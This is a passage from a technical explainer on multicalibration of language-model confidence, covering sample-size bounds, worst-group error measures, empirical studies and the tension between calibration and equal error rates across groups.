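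Fedorova and colleagues never use the corrected confidence as a reward in training, so their method does not reward the model for manipulating its reasoning.

### How many labelled answers the groups need

Two subjects and three confidence levels make six cells. With B = 6 and a failure probability of 10 percent, the earlier formula for simultaneous intervals gives half-widths of about 0.19 for medicine and 0.15 for history at the 0.7 level. Accuracy differs from stated confidence by 0.20 in both subjects, so the intervals are just narrow enough to detect the miscalibration. Exact binomial intervals are again much narrower, at about 0.41 to 0.59 for medicine and 0.83 to 0.94 for history.

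Adding groups widens the intervals only slightly if the cells stay large, because the width depends on the number of cells only through a logarithm. With 100 overlapping groups instead of two, the exact interval for the same 200 medical answers would have a half-width of about 0.13, still narrow enough to detect the failure. Small cells widen the intervals much more. If there were only 20 medical answers at 0.7 and 10 were correct, the exact interval with six cells would run from about 0.23 to 0.77, which includes 0.7.

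When groups don't overlap, each answer counts toward only one of them. Estimating every cell to within 0.05 would take about 3,400 answers in total for six equally common cells, and about 59,000 for twenty separate topics with three levels each.

The intervals are valid only if the evaluator chooses the groups before seeing the labels. The 120 wrong answers at 0.7 form a group with an accuracy of zero, but identifying them required the labels. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, point out that one can nearly always construct such a group for an imperfect forecaster. Searching through many groups for the worst one is a less obvious form of the same problem. If a system is perfectly calibrated at 0.7 and an evaluator checks 1,000 unrelated groups of 50 answers each, the largest gap will typically be about 0.2. The evaluator can use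 one set of answers to find suspicious groups and a fresh set to test them.

This problem arises in the correction algorithm even with a fixed list of groups, because each correction changes which answers share a confidence and so creates new cells. Drawing a fresh sample for every correction would take far too many answers, so the algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues uses the same sample for many checks. It passes the current confidence for each cell to a checking procedure. If the confidence is close enough to the share correct, the procedure only confirms this. Otherwise it returns an estimate of the share with a little random noise added. The sample can be reused because each result reveals very little about individual answers.

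If every group holds at least a fraction γ of the population, this takes on the order of

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 γ^1.5)

labelled answers. For α = γ = 0.1, the denominator makes this 10 million times the logarithm, before constants.

Researchers have since greatly improved on this rate. According to *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026), an error of ε requires on the order of

log(number of groups) / ε² + 1/ε³

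answers, ignoring smaller factors and provided that the list of groups isn't very short. One can think of the second term as about 1/ε confidence levels that each need about 1/ε² answers. With ε = 0.05, the expression is about 9,800 for 100 groups and 13,500 for a million. These are not actual sample sizes, because they leave out constants, but they show how little the number of groups matters.

Until this year, every method known to reach the best rate produced a randomised forecast, so the same answer could receive different confidences on different occasions. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) left open whether randomisation was necessary, and Noarov and Roth (2026) proved in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that it is not. An evaluator needs fewer answers if the forecasts only have to be calibrated overall and have an average confidence in each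 group that matches the share of correct answers, unless the number of groups is extremely large.

A tolerance for the whole list can allow large errors in small groups. In Detommaso and colleagues' definition, a group's squared calibration error may be as large as α divided by the group's share of all answers. With α = 0.002, this allows an RMS error of 0.06 for a group with half the answers and 0.45 for a group with 1 percent. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold every group to the same α, but their guarantee covers only groups above the minimum size γ.

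No sample is large enough to ensure calibration within every conceivable group. Some groups contain a single question, and calibration there requires the confidence to equal that question's true probability of a correct answer. If the system always gives the same answer to the same question, the forecaster would have to know which answers are right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a simple rule can identify from the available information, such as combinations of four attributes. Searching a very long list of these groups can still take too much computing time. They prove that learning a multicalibrated forecast is as hard as a standard problem in learning theory, finding a rule that predicts the labels slightly better than chance whenever the list contains one that predicts them well.

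### Measuring the worst group

A natural measure of multicalibration error is the largest calibration error in any group, but with many groups it mostly measures noise. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, correct for this as follows:

1. For each group, including the full set, compute the sample estimate of the cutoff calibration error.
2. Divide the result by the standard deviation that the group's average of label minus confidence would have if the system were perfectly calibrated.
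3. Take the largest value over all groups, and multiply by the standard deviation for the full set.

In the table, the cutoff error is 0.02 for the full set, or about 1.5 standard deviations. A perfectly calibrated system could average up to 1.6, so the full set looks fine by this measure. Medicine and history each have a cutoff error of 0.10, or 5.4 standard deviations. The final measure is 5.4 × 0.013, or about 0.07.

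Guy and colleagues tested the measure on forecasts of whether Californian households own a tablet computer. They generated up to 1,000 groups to check by repeatedly splitting the households on randomly chosen characteristics. Isotonic regression reduced the measure from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the scaling in steps 2 and 3, the worst group's error would have appeared to rise from 0.41 to 0.53, because tiny groups dominate the unscaled maximum. After isotonic regression, the full set's error was no larger than chance would produce, but the worst group was still about six standard deviations from perfect calibration.

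Guy and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling gives less weight to large errors in small groups. In the earlier veterinary example, 20 of the 1,000 answers at 0.9 had an accuracy of 0.4. If the groups in that example are the only ones, the measure is about 0.07, the same as for medicine and history, although the veterinary error is 0.5 and theirs is 0.1. An evaluator should therefore name the worst group and report its unscaled error and its size.

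### Whether ordinary training is enough

Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on images, text, and tables of personal and financial data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset. The algorithms did not improve the worst group's calibration for simple neural networks on the tables. Platt scaling and isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well as multicalibration, with far less computation and no settings to choose. The multicalibration algorithms were very sensitive to their settings and worked best with large datasets.

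There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Training with a proper score penalises a network for any consistent error within a group. If the network can recognise the group and has enough data, correcting the error lowers its score, so training should remove the error even if the group is not specified. The labelled examples set aside for a separate correction may also be more useful in training.

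That argument is much weaker for a language model's confidence in its own answers. Hansen and colleagues studied models trained to predict the label itself, whereas ordinary training does little to make a language model's P(True) match its accuracy on each topic. They also found that multicalibration can help models that are initially poorly calibrated, as well as large image and language models. Fedorova and colleagues' PopQA results are consistent with this, since correcting by topic did much better there than histogram binning.

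Some of the disappointing results may also be due to the algorithms. They round the confidences again after every correction so that enough answers share each level, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to this repeated rounding.

It makes sense to recalibrate the forecasts for all answers together first, then test the groups that matter on fresh data. If the forecasts for a group are still miscalibrated and the group has enough labelled answers, a separate correction is worthwhile, and it should lower the Brier score on data not used to fit it.

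### Calibration and equal error rates

Calibration within each group generally conflicts with another common standard of fairness, that errors be equally common in every group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in 2016 for a version of that standard that compares average confidences. Let b be a group's accuracy, u the average confidence of its correct answers and w that of its wrong ones. Calibration requires bu + (1 − b)w = b, which rearranges to w/(1 − u) = b/(1 − b). Two groups with the same u and w must therefore have the same accuracy, unless the system separates right from wrong answers perfectly. For example, after the two corrections at the table's 0.7 level, a user who accepts answers with a confidence above 0.6 accepts all 20 wrong history answers from that level and none of the 100 wrong medical ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that such differences needn't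 indicate discrimination, since they also arise when a forecaster correctly gives a rainy city a higher chance of rain than a dry one. Someone who still wants equal error rates can keep the calibrated confidences and apply different acceptance thresholds to different groups. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) shows that, for several fairness requirements, the best thresholds need only one adjustable number per group, even when the groups overlap.
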